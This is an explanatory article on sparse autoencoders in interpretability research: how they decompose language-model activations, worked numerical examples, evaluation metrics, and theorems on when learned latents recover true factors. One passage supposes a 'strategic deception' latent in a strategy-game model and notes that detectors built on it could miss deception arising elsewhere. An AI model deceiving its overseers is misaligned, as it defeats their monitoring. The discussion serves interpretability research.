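# Do sparse autoencoder features match the true factors behind a model's activations?

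## What sparse autoencoders do and why they are used

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites the long list of numbers that a language model holds at some layer while processing a word as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions seem interpretable. For example, one contributes almost only on text in Arabic script, and another on strings of DNA. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain trained networks by studying their internal parts. Researchers usually call the directions an SAE finds "features". They also use that word for whatever the model itself computes with, and how closely the two match is an open question.

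### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector, with 512 numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. Each position in the list corresponds roughly to one neuron. We can picture the vector as an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as an increase in neuron 3 with half as large a decrease in neuron 40. A single neuron corresponds to the direction along its own axis.

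Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly works poorly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer who sees this neuron fire learns little about the input, and switching it off disturbs how the model handles all four unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to a single concept monosemantic.

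The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis says that each concept has its own direction, and that the activation vector is approximately the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network stores more concepts than that, some directions must overlap. When one concept is active, the overlap makes others look slightly active too, an effect that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) called interference in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They argued that a network can tolerate interference if most concepts are absent most of the time, because overlapping concepts are then rarely active together, and because nonlinear steps in the network can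 filter out small amounts of noise.

For example, three concepts can share two dimensions if each is represented by an arrow of length 1 on a sheet of paper, with the arrows starting at the same point and spread 120 degrees apart. We can tell how much of a concept is present by measuring how far the activation vector reaches along that concept's arrow and counting any negative value as zero.

- If only the first concept is active, at strength 1, the three measurements are 1, −½ and −½. The negatives become zero and the readout is exact.
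- If the first two are active, their sum points directly away from the third arrow. The measurements are ½, ½ and −1, so the readout picks the right concepts at half their strength.
- If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel. The result is the same zero vector that appears when nothing is active, and no method of reading can tell the two cases apart.

If each of the three concepts appears independently on one token in a hundred, two or more appear together on only about three tokens in ten thousand, so the triangular arrangement causes almost no error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this triangle as a worked example. Elhage and colleagues found the same shape in small networks they trained on artificial data, but warned that it was "very unclear" what to generalise from these toy networks to real ones.

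Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts stored along two perpendicular directions, one per neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Some researchers now doubt that neurons need untangling at all. But if superposition is broadly right, reading a model means finding more directions than there are dimensions, and SAEs try to do this using only the activation vectors.

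### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The first, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The encoder subtracts an offset b_d, multiplies the result by a matrix W_e, and adds a second offset b_e, which works like a set of thresholds. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of the result, f(x), is the value of one latent, and a latent is active on an input if its value is above zero. An SAE normally has many more latents than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

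The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the decoder direction of latent 1, d₂ that of latent 2, and so on. Together these directions make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss small, on average, over a huge sample of activation vectors (8 billion of them for Bricken and colleagues):

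loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' absolute values multiplied by λ. Each decoder direction must have length 1. Otherwise, training could halve every latent's value and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The loss has no term for meaning or for what the model later does with the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues considered the second omission an advantage, because a latent's effect on the model's output isn't used in training and can therefore serve as an independent check.

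We can use the triangle from the drawing for a small calculation. The three decoder directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the rows of W_e are the same three directions. b_d is (1, 1), every entry of b_e is −0.1, and λ is 0.2. The activation vector is x = (3, 1).

1. Subtracting b_d leaves (2, 0).
2. Multiplying by the three rows gives 2, −1 and −1.
3. Adding b_e gives 1.9, −1.1 and −1.1, and ReLU turns these into 1.9, 0 and 0.
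4. The decoder returns (1, 1) + 1.9 × (1, 0) = (2.9, 1).
5. The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, so the loss is 0.39.

The latent values 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5 also rebuild (3, 1) exactly, because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel. Accuracy alone would therefore not favour the one-latent description, but the penalty does, because it raises the loss for these three values to 0.70. An L1 penalty also pushes an SAE to understate the strength of every concept slightly. Here, the exact one-latent value of 2 has a loss of 0.40, while the understated value of 1.9 has a loss of 0.39.

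Researchers usually judge a trained SAE by two numbers, L0 and explained variance. L0 is the number of latents active on an input, usually averaged over many inputs; in the example it is 1. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction reproduces. If the average activation vector is (1, 1), then x lies at a squared distance of 4 from the average, the squared reconstruction error is 0.01, and the explained variance on this one input is 1 − 0.01/4 = 99.75%. For a given training method and dictionary size, fewer active latents normally mean a worse reconstruction.

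A high score on a measure like this can make an SAE look better than it is. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation vector. Measured against the damage from setting the vector to zero, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But zeroing the vector damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction would score well by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred to compare the patched GPT-4 with models trained using less compute. It predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, so the small part that the SAE failed to reconstruct evidently mattered a great deal.

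Later designs keep this structure and mostly change how they enforce sparsity. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the k largest latents on each input, sets the rest to zero, and drops the penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced a version that keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so one token may use a single latent and another more than eighty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, in which each latent has its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their values. These three designs remedy the understatement in the worked example. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead addresses the level of detail at which latents describe the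 input. It nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires the first latents to reconstruct the input on their own, which should lead earlier latents to represent broad concepts and later ones to represent finer concepts.

### From sparse coding to large models

Sparse autoencoders address a problem that Olshausen and Field studied in the 1990s as sparse coding. Given many vectors, each the sum of a few unknown directions, the task is to find the directions. This is hard because 512 measurements cannot, in general, determine 4,096 unknowns. The unknowns can be recovered only if most of them are zero, and even then the exact version of the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

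An SAE is an approximate method that needs little compute. Bricken and colleagues chose it over stronger classical algorithms partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find structure in the activation vectors that the model itself cannot access. An SAE resembles an ordinary layer of the model, so it should have similar abilities. This second reason is a sensible guess about the model, and it shows that they cared about more than compression.

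The motive for sparse autoencoders came from Elhage and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that superposition arises in training when features are sparse. The Anthropic group first tried to build networks without superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Because the second loss is lower, training will tend to produce the polysemantic neuron. The group therefore turned to separating the features in networks that were already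 trained.

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 showed that this could work on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They found latents easier to describe than neurons or the directions from older statistical methods, although the advantage faded in the later layers. Weeks later, Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model in much more detail.

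Their Arabic-script latent shows why the results impressed people. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds similarly. The latent misses some Arabic text, including instances of the prefix for "the", and a different Arabic latent fires there. Replacing the layer's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The largest dictionary they tried, with 131,072 latents, kept 94.5%.

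In 2024, researchers applied the method to commercial models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used it on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used it on GPT-4 in June. These large dictionaries had many dead latents, which never fired. In one of the Claude dictionaries, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents fired in a long stretch of text. Gao and colleagues cut the share of dead latents to 7% in their largest SAE by changing how training starts and adding a term to the loss.

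### From a good description to the model's own factors

Researchers wanted sparse autoencoders to find a model's true features, not just a convenient description of its activations. Cunningham and colleagues stated this aim mathematically. They supposed that each activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown "ground truth network features", and they sought a dictionary with a close match for each one. They added that, according to earlier theory and experiments, reconstruction with an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated the data. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They leaned towards the first view because similar latents had appeared in two separately trained models.

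A low loss does not show that an SAE's features match the true factors behind a model's activations. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with only one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would have no error and the lowest useful L0, but its latents would reveal no underlying structure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovering a specified underlying structure as a separate goal from reconstruction and sparsity.

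Real dictionaries are finite, and people can make sense of many of their latents, which would not be true of an arbitrary lookup table. The argument for SAEs therefore depends heavily on readability. It holds that if a dictionary reconstructs activation vectors accurately, uses few latents at a time, and has latents that people can read, then those latents are the model's own factors, the variables that generate or organise the vectors.

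## What "one concept" and "true factor" mean

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a match between a latent and a true factor. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature. A definition of a match must specify what it takes for a latent to stand for one concept and what kind of thing a true factor is.

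### Four claims about a single latent

To call a latent monosemantic is to make up to four separate claims about it:

- Specificity: when the latent fires, the concept is present. (Statisticians call this precision.)
- Sensitivity: when the concept is present, the latent fires.
- Matching effect: changing the latent's value changes the network's output in a way that fits the concept.
- Use: the network relies on that effect when it processes ordinary text.

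Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent, A/1/3450, is a good test because Arabic script is easy to detect without the SAE. The script has its own blocks of character codes, so they could score each token by how much more likely it is in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. The concept is the script, which Farsi and Urdu also use.

There is strong evidence that the latent is specific to Arabic script, which makes up 81% of the tokens on which it fires but only 0.13% of all tokens. Arabic script's share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. Bricken and colleagues cared most about the strong activations, because a latent's effect on the output of their one-layer model is roughly proportional to its value. But they saw a similar pattern in other latents, and said it could be a sign that the latents are "not quite right". A latent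 whose direction is slightly off would respond weakly to things it should ignore.

The 81% figure measures specificity, not sensitivity. At that specificity, a latent that fired on 0.13% of all tokens would catch 81% of the Arabic ones, while a latent that fired on a tenth as many would catch 8%. Bricken and colleagues instead reported a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activity and their Arabic-script score, over 40 million tokens. For two rare on-off variables, the correlation is roughly the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity, so 0.74 could mean perfect specificity with 55% sensitivity, or 74% for both. This is only a rough guide because the latent's values are graded.

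The misses of latent A/1/3450 follow a pattern. It misses the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), which A/1/3134 covers. Many Arabic characters also take up two tokens, and A/1/3450 typically fires only on the second, while A/1/3399 fires on the first. So the dictionary represents Arabic script with one main latent and several others that fire where it doesn't.

Some latents with clear descriptions miss much more. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, then counted how many of the new texts made it fire. They tested an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of readability, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. These failures were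 not due to poor texts, since human judges rated 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% for other real examples. The true share of readable latents with poor sensitivity could be higher than 6%, because the test left out almost four in five of the sampled latents, which either fired too rarely or did not fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples.

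For the matching effect, Bricken and colleagues first calculated which next tokens the Arabic latent's direction makes more likely. The tokens it raised most were Arabic characters and pieces of them. They then intervened in two ways:

- They ablated the latent, subtracting its contribution from the activation vector. In a short passage where it had been active throughout, this worsened the prediction of every Arabic-script token and improved the prediction of a full stop.
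- They pinned it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10. The text that the model generated then fitted the Arabic interpretation.

Pinning shows what the direction can do in a context where the latent would normally be inactive, so it is evidence that the direction has a matching effect, but not that the network uses it. The ablation is better evidence of use, because the latent was already active on ordinary text and was improving the predictions. Neither test shows that the network treats Arabic script as one variable. If A/1/3450 were a blend of two variables that both favour Arabic tokens, removing it would hurt the same predictions.

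This case is also easier than most. A one-layer model has only a nearly linear step between this layer and its output, whereas later layers in a deeper model could transform the latent's contribution or not use it. Bricken and colleagues said they had cherry-picked latents whose concepts are easy to define, and that a concept such as fantasy games would be much harder to score.

Whether two latents' effects match can depend on which output tokens one counts. Bricken and colleagues found two latents, from separately trained models, that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations. The latents' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on next-token scores were negatively correlated. Each latent strongly favoured only the full stop that comes after "pone". The negative correlation came from small effects on many other tokens, most of which were probably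 too implausible in that position to matter.

A description of the text on which a latent fires cannot settle the last two claims. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that even an accurate description leaves out how the model's computation changes when the latent is activated or suppressed. Some latents may not stand for a concept in the usual sense. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes "value-like" latents, which carry the same information across contexts, from "pointer-like" latents, which keep only the same function. A pointer-like latent could therefore have a definite function in the network but not represent a topic.

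### How broad is one concept?

All four claims depend on already knowing what the concept is. The neuron that correlates most with the Arabic latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. It is polysemantic if each language is a concept, and monosemantic if "non-English text" is one. The Arabic latent has the same problem because it covers at least three languages. It looks monosemantic because "Arabic script" is a natural category for people, but the network may or may not divide text the same way.

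Whether a concept gets one latent or several also depends on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, they found three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that turn into ordinary text when decoded. With 16,384, they found many more.

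The finer latents reflect real differences. The model's tokeniser merges neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token cannot come before another digit. The digit latent therefore scores digits much lower as the next token than the letter latent does. Otherwise the two latents predict largely the same tokens, so the broad base64 category is also real.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would find some ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary gives a less specific summary of the same set. If so, the broad base64 latent is a fair summary of several true factors but not one itself. But the conjecture gives no way to tell when latents have split all the way into true features.

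*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) suggests that economy of description could determine the right level of detail. It imagines someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree" to save effort. To describe a tree standing alone, this person also needs a word like "nosidewalk". This vocabulary is no smaller than "tree" and "sidewalk", and it takes two words to describe the lone tree instead of one. Economy therefore favors separate words for things that vary separately. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together, the data would provide no way to separate them.

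Some evidence supports this view. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on two models that turn texts into vectors, and about 70% of the directions in their 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. That is hard to explain if the size of the dictionary alone determines the level of detail. On this account, though, a concept is whatever has its own entry in an efficient dictionary, and people may find some of those entries hard to interpret.

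### Three senses of "true factor"

Researchers use "true feature" and similar phrases for at least three different things:

1. A cause in the world that shaped the data, such as an author's choice to write in Arabic.
2. An atom of a sparse sum that generates the activation vectors. Peng and colleagues write the vector for an input x as z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M. Each a is a fixed direction and each z is its strength on that input. The number of atoms M may be enormous, but at most K of the strengths are above zero on any one input.
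3. A variable that the network's later computation reads, so that its value helps determine what later layers do.

For Arabic script, the three may well be the same. They can differ, however, as in a thought experiment from an online discussion among interpretability researchers. A network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers process the request and produce fifty numbers, for furriness, size, tail length and so on. The next thirty layers draw the picture from these numbers alone. Someone then trains an SAE on activation vectors from the second half, using requests for a thousand kinds of animal.

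An SAE could rebuild every vector exactly from either fifty attribute directions, with about fifty latents active each time, or a thousand animal directions, with only one active. With enough latents, it would probably learn the animal directions, including a latent for "giraffe", because its training rewards sparsity. "Giraffe" is a factor in the first sense, since somebody asked for a giraffe, and in the second, since the vectors are sparse sums of animal directions. But it isn't one in the third sense, because the drawing layers work only with attributes such as tail length.

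The giraffe latent would pass every test that the Arabic latent passed. It fires on requests for giraffes and nothing else, removing it spoils the drawing, and raising it makes a giraffe appear. The difference between the list of animals and the fifty numbers would show up only in new situations. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if it had never seen a unicorn in training. The list of animals has no entry for a unicorn, so it gives no reason to expect this. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The first is that a factor can be predicted from the activation vector, and the fifth is successful intervention. The sixth requires an account that predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to, which the list of animals does not do.

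One reply in the discussion was that language models are different because they do a huge number of things, but only about one at a time. The fifty attributes would be inactive whenever the model was working on Latin grammar or computer code, so they would also be sparse across all its inputs. An SAE that has to cover all those tasks may also have too few latents to give each of a thousand animals its own, and would do better with fifty shared attributes. This makes a separate giraffe latent less likely in a language model. But the answer then depends on how many latents the researcher allows, and a larger dictionary could still lead the SAE to learn one for giraffes.

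The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features ...* gives two more hypothetical cases. In the first, a model trains on text that excludes Wikipedia, and researchers then train an SAE on its activations over text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE may well find a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, although nothing in the model's training favored a separate direction for it. In the second, an SAE finds a "strategic deception" latent in a model that plays strategy games, but a more general variable for power dynamics produces the deception. Anyone who used the latent to detect deception would miss cases where the same variable produces it in other settings.

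The post's concern is that an SAE may have a latent only because a concept is common in its training data. It proposes testing whether someone given five real features and five made-up ones could tell which are real from the model itself, without the dataset. This criticism doesn't apply to the reverse case, where an SAE lacks a latent because the concept was missing from its training data. For example, Sharkey and colleagues mention that SAEs trained on general text tend to lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them.

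Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features. In terms of the three senses, they looked for atoms of a sparse sum without assuming that the model computes with them. They worried that a very strong method might recover features that the model cannot access, which would be factors in the second sense but not the third. An activation vector may contain a pattern that a powerful algorithm can extract but no later layer does. A weak method is less likely to recover such patterns, but it still can, since even a simple encoder can respond to a direction that later layers ignore.

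They also say that a decomposition is useful if people can interpret when each feature is active, the feature's effects are consistent with that interpretation, and the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. These are sensible requirements for a tool, but the list of animals would meet all of them.

### Matching a direction and matching its activations

Even in the second sense, a latent can match an atom's direction, its pattern of activity, or both. Peng and colleagues define the two kinds of recovery separately. Let atom i have unit direction aᵢ and strength zᵢ, and let latent j have unit decoder direction dⱼ and value fⱼ.

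- Direction recovery: for some latent j, the cosine similarity of dⱼ and aᵢ is above a chosen threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
- Activation recovery: for some latent j and some cutoff τ, the inputs with fⱼ > τ are nearly the same as the inputs with zᵢ > 0. The measure is the F1 score, 2PS/(P + S), where P is specificity and S is sensitivity. It too must be above a threshold.

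Neither implies the other. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves a closely related result about pairs of latents. In one of its constructions, every activation vector is a single direction g multiplied by a strength z. Two latents both have g as their decoder direction, but they never fire on the same input, because one fires only when z is at most 2 and the other only when z is above 2. Together they reconstruct every vector exactly.

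A plain ReLU encoder couldn't split a factor that way, because it cannot switch a latent on and then off again as z grows, but it can split a factor by context. Suppose Arabic script has strength z, between 0 and 1, along direction g, and a second factor b is 1 on the prefix "al-" and 0 elsewhere, along a direction perpendicular to g. One latent computes ReLU(z − b) and another computes ReLU(z + b − 1), and both add g to the reconstruction in proportion to their activation. Away from the prefix, the first returns z and the second returns 0. On the prefix, they swap. A third latent represents b. The reconstruction is exact, and only one of the two Arabic latents is active at a time, so the split adds a latent to the dictionary without increasing the number active on any token. Both latents recover the direction of Arabic script perfectly, but if half of all Arabic tokens were prefixes, each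 would have a specificity of 1, a sensitivity of 0.5 and an F1 score of only 0.67.

The opposite failure can happen when one factor is present only if another is. Suppose that "potatoes" never appears without "food", and that their directions p and q are perpendicular. An input with food at strength 2 and potatoes at strength 1 gives the vector 2q + p, which equals 3q + (p − q). So an SAE can use p − q, rescaled to length 1, as its potato direction, and compensate by raising the food latent whenever potatoes are present. Both latents still fire on exactly the right inputs, but the potato direction now has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true one. With p − 3q, and a larger correction to the food latent, the similarity falls to 0.32. The TopK objective doesn't favor the true directions, because every version uses two latents and leaves no error. Peng and colleagues therefore guarantee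 only activation recovery for hierarchies of this kind.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* also finds that neither kind of recovery implies the other in general. The two coincide under special conditions, such as when a single factor dominates the inputs that a latent picks out.

A latent could even pass both tests and still have the wrong effect. Suvorikova and colleagues describe two almost parallel directions, u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If later layers respond only to v, the two directions have opposite effects on the output. Suppose the first is the true factor and an SAE learns the second, with the right activations. The SAE would reproduce the factor's contribution with a squared error of only 4%, so the mistake would add little to its loss. But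 anyone who raised the latent to strengthen the factor's effect would weaken it instead. This is an extreme case, since it requires later layers to be unaffected by u, which makes up almost all of each direction.

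## What can be proved about recovering the true factors

A proof that an SAE's latents are the factors a network computes with would have to establish five things:

1. Each activation vector is a sum of a few fixed directions, with strengths that vary from input to input.
2. Given the directions, only one sparse set of strengths produces each vector.
3. Only one dictionary describes all the vectors sparsely.
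4. Training finds this dictionary, and the encoder computes the right strengths.
5. Later layers use these factors.

Existing theorems assume the first statement and prove versions of the next three under further conditions. None proves the fifth, and no theorem about activation vectors alone could. For example, two networks could be identical up to layer 10 and different afterwards. They would produce the same activation vectors at layer 10, so the same training run would give the same dictionary for both, even if their later layers use different variables.

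### Cases in which recovery is impossible

Suppose two factors have perpendicular directions, and their strengths are independent and follow the same bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero. The activation vectors then form a round cloud. If we turn both directions by 45 degrees, the strengths along the new directions are again independent and follow the same bell curve. Both pairs of directions produce exactly the same cloud, so we cannot tell from any amount of data which pair is the true one. In general, if x = Az and the entries of z are independent standard Gaussians, then x = (AR)(Rᵀz) for any rotation R, and Rᵀz has the same distribution as z.

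Sparsity breaks this symmetry. If each factor is zero on most inputs, most of the non-zero vectors lie on one of two lines, and only the true pair of directions lies along those lines.

Sparsity doesn't help identify factors that always occur together. Suppose two such factors have directions a₁ and a₂. If the second factor's strength is always c times the first's strength z, their joint contribution is z(a₁ + c·a₂), the same as that of a single factor with direction a₁ + c·a₂. If the two strengths vary independently, the joint contributions fill a wedge between a₁ and a₂. The edges of a slightly wider wedge, such as a₁ − 0.2a₂ and a₂ − 0.2a₁, describe the same contributions equally well, again with two positive strengths.

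Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence alone cannot identify factors that an unknown nonlinear function has mixed. Their construction turns almost any set of continuous variables into independent ones by replacing the first variable with its percentile, the second with its percentile among cases with the same value of the first, and so on. Rotating the variables first can produce a different result, so the same data have infinitely many sets of independent factors. Locatello and colleagues proved a related theorem in 2019 about disentanglement, the attempt to learn representations in which each entry stands for one factor. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix every factor with every other and leave the joint distribution unchanged. A method that has only unlabelled data and allows any decoder therefore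 cannot tell the original factors from the mixed ones.

Neither theorem rules out SAEs recovering the true factors. Both allow arbitrary nonlinear mixing, while an SAE's decoder is linear. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues also requires the factors to have a density, and a factor that is exactly zero on most inputs doesn't have one. When the mixing is linear, classical methods can recover all the factors if they are independent, there are no more of them than dimensions, and at most one is Gaussian. In superposition there are more factors than dimensions, so the theory of SAEs relies on sparsity instead.

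### When a sparse code is unique

A list of strengths is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. Suppose two k-sparse lists, a and b, produce the same activation vector from a dictionary D, so that Da = Db. Then D(a − b) = 0, and a − b has at most 2k non-zero entries. If the all-zero list is the only 2k-sparse list that D sends to zero, then a − b must be zero, so a and b are the same list.

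This condition is usually stated using the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. The code is unique if the spark is greater than 2k. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), which applies the rule to SAEs, notes that computing the spark is NP-hard. But directions picked at random meet the condition with probability one, as long as the space has at least 2k dimensions. A 512-dimensional layer could therefore have unique codes with up to 256 active factors, however many factors there were in total.

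This is too optimistic for real data, because some sets of directions will almost cancel, and a small error in the activation vector could then change the code completely. A stronger condition requires ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every 2k-sparse v, with some fixed γ above zero. If two codes produce vectors that differ by e, the codes then differ by at most e/γ. Random dictionaries meet this condition if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k log(m/k), where m is the number of directions. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, a layer can still hold far more factors than it has dimensions.

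In the triangle of three arrows, any two arrows are independent, but all three add up to zero. The spark is 3, so the rule guarantees unique codes only for one active factor. But an SAE's latents cannot be negative, and under that restriction codes with two active factors are also unique. Every point on the sheet lies on an arrow or between two neighbouring ones, so there is only one way to reach it with at most two positive strengths. The spark condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for non-negative codes.

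### When the dictionary is unique

An SAE has to learn the directions as well as the strengths. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the spark condition is enough for this too, given suitable data. The order and scale of the directions can never be determined, since listing the directions differently, or doubling a direction and halving its strengths, produces the same activations.

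The proof is short if only one factor is active at a time. Every activation vector is then a multiple of one true direction. If a second dictionary also uses one direction per vector, it must contain a direction parallel to each true direction. The spark condition rules out parallel true directions, so no direction in the second dictionary can be parallel to two of them. If the dictionaries are the same size, each direction in the second is therefore parallel to exactly one true direction.

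When each vector combines two active factors, the vectors made from factors 1 and 2 lie in a plane. A rival dictionary has only finitely many pairs of directions, so if there are enough vectors in this plane, it must use the same pair for at least two that are not parallel. Those two vectors determine the plane, so the rival pair must span it. The plane of factors 1 and 2 meets the plane of factors 1 and 3 only along the direction of factor 1, and a rival dictionary of the same size must contain that direction. Factors that always occur together are a problem because, if factor 1 never appears without factor 2, there is no other plane to separate them.

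This result is the best mathematical support for the usual argument for SAEs, that reconstruction and sparsity imply recovery of the true factors. Under its conditions, any method that reconstructs the data exactly with k active directions has found the true dictionary and the true strengths, so nobody has to interpret the latents to confirm it.

But the theorem applies only if the method uses the right number of directions and reconstructs every vector without error. It also requires an enormous amount of data. One version requires k + 1 random examples of every combination of k factors. With 4,096 factors and k = 20 active at a time, there are about 7 × 10⁵³ combinations, while Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 × 10⁹ activation vectors. Hillar and Sommer pointed out that experiments succeed with much less data than their bounds require.

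Later work relaxed several of these conditions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proved that small errors in reconstruction cause only proportionally small errors in the recovered directions. It also showed that most combinations of factors need never occur, as long as every factor belongs to the same number of combinations and is the only one shared by all the combinations that contain it. For example, the factors can be arranged in a ring and combined only in runs of k neighbours, which gives one combination per factor. The guarantee still requires a huge number of examples of each combination, although the paper's simulations of small cases succeeded with a small fraction of that number.

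Garfinkle and Hillar also covered dictionaries with more directions than there are true factors, which matters because nobody knows how many factors a language model has. If there are m true factors, each appearing in r of the combinations that occur, a dictionary with e extra directions must still contain at least m − (r − 1)e of the true ones. With 1,000 factors and r = 10, an SAE with 1,050 latents must contain at least 550 of the factors, but the theorem guarantees nothing for an SAE with 1,112 or more. Larger SAEs might still recover every factor, since all these conditions are sufficient but nobody has shown that they are necessary.

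Far fewer examples are enough when the data are random. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) proves that, for n directions in n dimensions, about n log n examples determine the decomposition if the strengths are random and sparse. It also gives an efficient algorithm for finding the decomposition. The result does not cover superposition, where there are more directions than dimensions.

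### Dictionaries that are too small

An SAE for a large model may have far fewer latents than the model has factors. Peng and colleagues study what such an SAE can still recover. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sparse sum of at most K active factors, and that the factors' directions meet the stronger condition with γ.

Their first theorem covers dictionaries that reproduce every vector exactly. Suppose the true dictionary has M directions, with at most K active for any vector. A rival counts as efficient if it has the same M and K, or needs fewer than K active directions, or has fewer than M directions and needs fewer than 2K active ones. If the data are rich enough, the true dictionary is the only efficient one. A smaller dictionary must therefore use at least 2K active directions on some inputs.

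"Rich enough" means that for every set of K factors, the combinations of strengths that occur when exactly those factors are active do not fit inside finitely many lower-dimensional slices. For K = 2, they must not all lie on a finite number of lines. The animal-drawing network from the earlier thought experiment fails this test because its thousand kinds of animal give only a thousand points. A dictionary with one direction per animal can therefore describe every point with a single active latent. If the fifty attributes varied freely, no finite list of animals could describe all the points this way.

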